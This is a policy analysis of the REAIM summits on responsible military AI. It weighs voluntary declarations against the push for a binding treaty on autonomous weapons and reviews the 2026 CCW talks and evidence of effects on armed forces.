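Human Rights Watch suspected that voluntary measures appeal to countries that oppose new law but want to be seen "doing something". American policy in 2023 fits this description. Two weeks after the Hague summit, the US State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense in written answers that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", and offered its new declaration as a foundation for dialogue on responsible use. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that the declaration was a complement and not a substitute, but it complemented the allies' proposal in Geneva, which was not a treaty.

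The US State Department expected treaty negotiations to fail because states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. A broad definition of an autonomous weapon would include a landmine, while China's would cover only indiscriminate weapons that no human oversees and nobody can switch off. Air defence systems such as the Patriot, which can identify and shoot at incoming threats automatically, fall somewhere between. The State Department urged treaty supporters to back the allies' proposal as an intermediate step, because a treaty would require the same clarification of existing law. This argument has some merit, but PAX had already observed that negotiators often settle definitions only at the end, and a government that dislikes a treaty can always say that more groundwork is needed.

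The suspicion is less plausible for other opponents of a treaty. Docherty and Wareham named India, Russia and the United States as the most persistent of them. India declined to endorse the Call, and the hosts did not invite Russia. The United States did not sign the 2026 text, although doing so would have been an easy way to appear active on the issue.

Not every critic thought that voluntary principles did harm. The Arms Control Association titled its 2023 assessment *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*. Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, objected that any state could endorse the American principles, claim to follow them and then "violate them with impunity". States could do the same with REAIM's texts. But Klare also told Breaking Defense that any system of control, voluntary or not, would have to address the issues in the declaration. On that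 view, the principles are a poor substitute for a treaty but a useful outline of what one should cover. Involvement in REAIM also did not stop Denise Garcia, of its Global Commission, from calling for binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### What "responsible" takes for granted

The hosts gave critics evidence that they expected armies to adopt AI. In a concept note for the first summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) wanted the military advantages of AI "put to good use" while governments addressed the risks. The script of the summit's promotional video, *About REAIM 2023*, describes military AI as "essential for defending our global values". At the summit, the American under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins spoke of "responsible speed". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*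 (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, concludes that the "responsible AI" approach is meant "to facilitate, not prohibit" the military use of AI.

In a speech printed in Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), Spain's chief of defence, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, called AI "an operational and strategic necessity" and linked the summit to "combat superiority". He also described keeping a human in the loop as a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement.

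The defenders' best reply is that this requirement gives "responsible" some content. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in 2024 that being responsible entails compliance with international law, human accountability, reliability, appropriate human involvement and better explainability. An army that took these standards seriously would have to reject some systems. Yet the summit texts don't identify any system that fails them, and each government judges its own compliance.

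The summit hosts also grouped very different uses together as "military AI". Nobody needs to debate whether an army should adopt software that schedules repairs or handles payroll, so it makes sense to ask only how to use it well. For a weapon that selects people as targets, the main question is whether to adopt it at all. By grouping the two together, the hosts applied to such weapons the assumption that the technology will be adopted, which is harmless for payroll software.

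### Exhibitors

The campaign's 2024 statement described REAIM as "also an industry event" that favours those with a vested interest in more military automation. At the Seoul summit, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai displayed a model of Tenebris, a 14-ton unmanned vessel it was developing with the American software company Palantir for reconnaissance near enemy lines. The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai showcases USV technology at REAIM Summit* (2024) includes a photograph of South Korea's foreign and defence ministers inspecting the model. Korea Aerospace Industries and a state defence research agency presented unmanned air and land combat systems.

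In A Coruña, the Spanish company ARQUIMEA (2026) promoted its technology for unmanned systems and loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they have a target to dive into. The technology, called novelty detection, recognises when surroundings become unfamiliar to the system. This is a safety function, since AI often fails in unfamiliar conditions, and the hosts hoped to encourage such engineering. But ARQUIMEA also advertised that its systems can then adapt their perception, decisions and actions autonomously, on missions that include precision strikes. PAX wanted a treaty to ban weapons that can use machine learning to change critical parameters by themselves during an operation. Whether the Spanish product would fall under such a ban depends on what it adapts, which the company did not specify in its announcement.

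An exhibition shows that companies had something to gain and had access to ministers, but not that they influenced the outcome documents, and the campaign did not identify any clause they had obtained. There are also good reasons to include companies. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, is preparing a framework for responsible behaviour by industry and considers companies' participation critical to the framework's usefulness. However, companies could take part without a sales display, and the display made it easier for critics to doubt the hosts' motives.

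### Software already in use

Stop Killer Robots supported its 2024 warning with examples from current wars. Israel had used software in Gaza that suggested people to strike, and the United States had used decision support systems to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. The campaign argued that states should say whether these uses were acceptable and what would make them "responsible". If states could not, the campaign saw "little utility" in the discussions.

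More recently, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in the air strikes on Iran that began in the same month as the A Coruña summit. Civil society groups quoted in JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) said that AI tools had enabled strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, an average of about one every minute and a half. Because many officers work at once, this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, but it explains why the groups feared that human approval was becoming a formality.

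These cases help the critics show that delay is harmful, but they are weaker evidence that REAIM delays the right remedy. In most of them a person formally approved the target, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not have applied. American officials had made this point in 2023, when they warned that an algorithm could mistake a hospital for a military base even with a human pulling the trigger. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2023), issued by independent scholars a week before the first summit, also urged that regulatory debates include decision support systems. REAIM covers these systems, which the CCW talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out.

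The critics' answer is that covering a subject achieves little without limits, and the Blueprint sets none on decision support.

### From missing limits to laws on all military AI

By 2026, the campaign had concluded from Gaza that military AI needed more law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) sent campaigners to A Coruña to demand "laws – not guidelines". Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, wanted the tools discussed at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons, and rejected any weapon or tool that treats a person as "a data point for killing". This time the campaign did not repeat its warning about distraction. Minor called REAIM an "opportunity" for states to take stock, though she expected it to produce only unenforceable guidelines.

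In June 2026 the campaign joined Amnesty International, the digital rights group Access Now and many others in calling for a halt to AI in the military "kill chain", the process of finding, approving and attacking a target. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports their position that AI should not recommend, prioritise or support human targeting at all. In *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Access Now's Marwa Fatafta argued that the violence in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran "shatters any claim that these systems can be deployed responsibly". For targeting software, the groups therefore reject REAIM's premise that militaries can use AI responsibly, however good the summit texts are.

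A few Dutch and European groups had gone further still in 2023. *Open letter* (2023), from ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, asked the Dutch government for a moratorium on developing any military AI until it had clear policies and robust systems for managing the effects on human rights. Eight other organisations also signed, including PAX and Article 36, and the signatories' main worry was harm to marginalised communities. *Alliance Against Military AI*, by Waag Futurelab, another signatory, gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a reason not to trust the state with such systems. In that scandal, the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

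The treaty that Stop Killer Robots seeks would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others in every country that joined. The moratorium would have applied to one country and could have ended once safeguards were in place, but until then it would have stopped work even on logistics software. Two organisations that supported the treaty signed the letter, but that does not make the moratorium the coalition's policy. An argument against halting all military AI therefore does not address the case for a treaty.

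When the campaign wanted rules only on autonomous weapons, it could see the summits as a detour into other subjects. It now also wants law on targeting software, so it needs governments to discuss the systems that REAIM added to the agenda. Its remaining objection is that the summits produce no law. At the UN's first informal exchange on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026, governments considered a binding ban on AI in targeting, as well as voluntary pledges and exchanges of information. According to Klare, Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure, the United States stayed away, and the participants reached no consensus.

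## What the record since 2023 shows about each side's claims

The Dutch ministers expected a voluntary text to attract rival powers, and campaigners expected the summits to hold back a treaty. Events since 2023 test both predictions. There is also some evidence, though much less, on whether any army has changed its practice because of REAIM.

### Great powers and the voluntary texts

A voluntary format did not keep the great powers in, as China dropped out in 2024 and the United States in 2026. Their reasons are harder to establish. Neither RSIS's February commentary nor *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) reports an official explanation from either government.

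China may have refused to endorse the Blueprint because of its clause on human control over nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states dislike such language, and all of them voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained, according to RSIS. But four of them had accepted the clause in Seoul, and it cannot explain why China also refused the Pathways, which has no such clause. China may have been willing to endorse only the vaguest of the three texts. The sequence fits that explanation, but it would also fit a general worsening of relations.

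RSIS describes the political background to the 2026 summit as one of worsening relations between China and the United States, and disputes between the United States and Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. The hosts had planned to hold the summit in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum during the delay.

The American refusal in A Coruña probably had more to do with the change of administration than with anything in the summit's text. The United States had written the Political Declaration, and under President Biden the countries that had joined it held one plenary meeting and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. According to Harjani, all efforts to advance the declaration paused when the administration changed in early 2025. The pause also shows a weakness of voluntary commitments, which a new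 government can drop without formally withdrawing.

The great powers' behaviour elsewhere in 2026 also counts against the hosts' prediction. In June the United States stayed away from the UN's informal exchange on military AI, which could not bind anyone. Yet in November it took part in the CCW conference, where most participants wanted binding rules. One difference is that the CCW's consensus rule gave it a veto if it attended. A veto may do more than a voluntary format to keep a major power involved, though two meetings in one year are thin evidence.

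Smaller states had other reasons not to endorse. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations that the REAIM hosts held with UNIDIR in 2025. Several Latin American and Caribbean states disliked the Blueprint's nuclear clause because they feared that rules on controlling nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate. Some governments first saw the text at the summit. Others regarded REAIM as a Western project or wanted the UN to host any talks between states. Participants also saw the non-binding format as a problem because each state could implement as much or as little as it liked.

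In a February 2026 commentary, RSIS judged REAIM's future uncertain because fewer states had endorsed the Pathways and nobody had offered to host another summit. On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026). Harjani, who co-wrote the commentary, takes the announcement as a sign that middle powers can sustain the series by themselves, but he thinks REAIM still has to show what it adds to the UN's work. He advises Kenya not to make another outcome document the main goal, and suggests working groups that write guidelines on specific problems, a permanent platform for companies, and more training through regional meetings.

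### The treaty talks of autumn 2026

Support for negotiations grew during the years the summits were held. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the CCW expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the CCW.

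In October 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol to follow the same year. The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A protocol is an additional treaty under the CCW that binds the states that join it. The CCW has five protocols, and its members adopted the most recent in 2003. On 22 October, a group of 50 states including France, Germany and Italy called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

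The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The proposal won strong support on 29 October, when 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained. China did not vote against it, although it had declined REAIM's voluntary text eight months earlier. An "instrument" can be non-binding, so a vote for the resolution was not necessarily a vote for a treaty.

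The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the midpoint, the campaign had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* records. A clear majority supported Schialer's plan and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed behind closed doors:

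| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets, the sign of disagreement, around all the operative parts; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
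| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |
| Final mandate | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, but cites fewer specific US objections. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law.

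Lex International, which publishes Løvold's newsletter, advocates new law on these weapons, so he is not a neutral observer. But Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, confirmed the main point. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate" instead (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

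The states now have two years to produce a text, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. Adopting it as a protocol would require consensus, so Russia and the United States could each use their vetoes again. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had called any mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". This criticism is harsh, since the new mandate covers the instrument itself and the 2023 mandate covered only "elements" of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

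### Whether the summits held the treaty back

REAIM is unlikely to have diverted the states that did most to weaken the mandate. Russia had never endorsed a REAIM text, and the United States was no longer among the endorsers by November. The list of opponents has also changed little. In September 2026, Lex International named Israel as well as the three states that Docherty and Wareham had singled out (India, Russia and the United States), according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

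Several states have both endorsed REAIM and supported efforts toward a treaty, which suggests that one is not a substitute for the other. Austria was one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and it is also among the 45 states on Spain's list of endorsers of the Pathways. France and Germany are on that list too, and both joined the call for a strict mandate. Pakistan endorsed the Pathways and co-hosted a REAIM consultation in Islamabad in 2025. At the Geneva conference, its delegation said the choice before states "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

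Other states backed only one of the two efforts. Brazil helped to propose the negotiations but has not endorsed the Pathways, the 2026 summit text. The United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Pathways but did not back the 50-state call. It therefore fits the campaigners' suspicion that governments use REAIM as an excuse better than Russia or the United States does, although a government can reject a strict timetable for other reasons. The Pathways has 45 endorsers, so at least 53 of the 98 states that the campaign counts as treaty supporters, a majority, have not endorsed it.

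These comparisons show that the two commitments are compatible, but not how fast support for a treaty would have grown without the summits, or whether some governments would have pushed harder for one. A government's statement to the UN that it saw no need to negotiate because REAIM already dealt with the problem would be direct evidence of diversion. The final-night objections that Løvold reports concern the wording and Russia's instructions, neither of which depends on REAIM. But his article covers one conference, and governments have made many other statements on these weapons since 2023.

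Afina's report provides some support for the campaigners' point about limited attention. Some states told UNIDIR that they lacked the money and staff to take part properly in every forum, but they gave priority to the General Assembly's First Committee, which suggests that REAIM was losing the competition for their time. States at REAIM's own meetings also complained that nobody had explained how it related to the talks on autonomous weapons, although the hosts had described the two efforts as complementary. A few wanted governments to acknowledge the connection, while others feared that this would blur two separate subjects.

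Stop Killer Robots has itself moved towards the view that other work can complement its push for a treaty. In an undated explanation of why it decided to cover targeting software as well as autonomous weapons, the campaign argued that setting norms in related areas could "directly or indirectly advance" its main goal of a treaty, though it did not say that REAIM's norms do so.

### What armies have changed

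The best evidence that REAIM has affected armed forces also comes from the 2025 consultations. Participants reported that REAIM's discussions and documents had informed Article 36 legal reviews of new weapons. This influence would matter because a legal review can stop a purchase. Participants also credited REAIM with bringing institutions together to work on these reviews, secure data practices and certification.

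But Afina does not name the states concerned or identify any weapon that a government rejected or altered as a result. South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and UNIDIR had advised all three governments that hosted the summits, so the participants were assessing REAIM in front of people who had helped shape it. Many states also had a legal duty to conduct these reviews before REAIM existed. The report is reasonable evidence that some officials used REAIM's material in their work, but it contains no evidence that the material changed their decisions.

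National strategies are even weaker evidence. Afina found that states had made significant progress on them since early 2024 and saw this as a "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue. Participants mentioned strategies from Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam, but some of these are general AI strategies that may merely apply to the armed forces as well. Governments had many reasons to write such documents then, and India is on the list although it endorsed neither the Call nor the Pathways. Strategies may also lead to REAIM endorsements rather than the reverse, because many states told UNIDIR they needed to finish a national strategy or policy before they could endorse a REAIM text.

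The same problem affects the more specific measures, which states reported in 2025, before the Pathways existed. One state had set up a unit in its armed forces to make sure that military AI complied with humanitarian law. Another had a framework for testing whether defence AI was trustworthy, and some procurement practices included requirements for transparency and explainability. These measures resemble what the Pathways recommends, so the drafters in A Coruña may have written down good practice that governments already followed. The document can still help countries that have no such rules, but any effect on them would come after February 2026.

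It is also unclear whether REAIM influenced regional bodies. In October 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, a conference of defence ministers from the Americas included a working group on the "responsible development, application and governance" of military AI. Southeast Asian defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in early 2025. The timing and vocabulary suggest a connection with REAIM, but Afina does not describe either development as a result of it.

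Kenya's Ministry of Defence presents the country's national AI strategy for 2025–2030 and its armed forces' centre of excellence for AI and cyber operations as national achievements. It does not attribute them to REAIM, even in an announcement meant to celebrate Kenya's role in the summit series. One would most expect to find a link in Kenya, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and held African consultations in 2024 and 2025.

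REAIM did provide some training directly. At each consultation in 2025, UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise based on a fictional scenario. Participants chose what assurances to demand from the supplier of an AI system, such as a swarm of surveillance drones, then decided how to respond when something went wrong. This suited the many governments that expect to buy military AI from abroad. But officials change jobs, and states complained that REAIM had no way to preserve what earlier participants had learned and no clear point of contact between summits. These gaps also make it hard to trace whether anyone has put the texts into practice.

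### From the summits to the UN

REAIM's influence is easiest to trace at the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, led both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, and Kenya belonged to the core group behind them. Resolution 79/239, adopted in 2024, led to the Secretary-General's report of June 2025, which compiled the views of states and others. Resolution 80/58, adopted in 2025, provided for the informal exchanges in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. RSIS describes the resolutions as an effort to bring ideas from the summits to more states. The shared sponsors, subject and purpose link REAIM to the resolutions much more strongly than to national strategies, although the two founders could have proposed the resolutions without holding any summits.

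The UN track may also have drawn support away from REAIM. RSIS calls it "misleading" to blame the resolutions for the lower number of endorsements in 2026, since REAIM's founders sponsored them. Their sponsorship answers the suspicion that the resolutions were a rival project, but the resolutions could still have reduced endorsements. Once the General Assembly had taken up military AI, governments that preferred the UN had less reason to endorse a text written elsewhere, and many governments at the consultations expressed that preference.

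So far the UN discussions have produced less agreement than the summits. Harjani notes that the REAIM texts identified specific areas of consensus, while the Secretary-General's report and the June exchanges did not. He wants to keep the summits for technical questions that do not suit the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI and how it affects commanders' decisions. GCSP sees the exchanges as a possible start for a single permanent forum on military AI, though it expects the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the A Coruña summit that REAIM was "at an inflection point". A significant number of states had already said at the consultations that REAIM might have to change its structure and objectives to leave more room for the UN.
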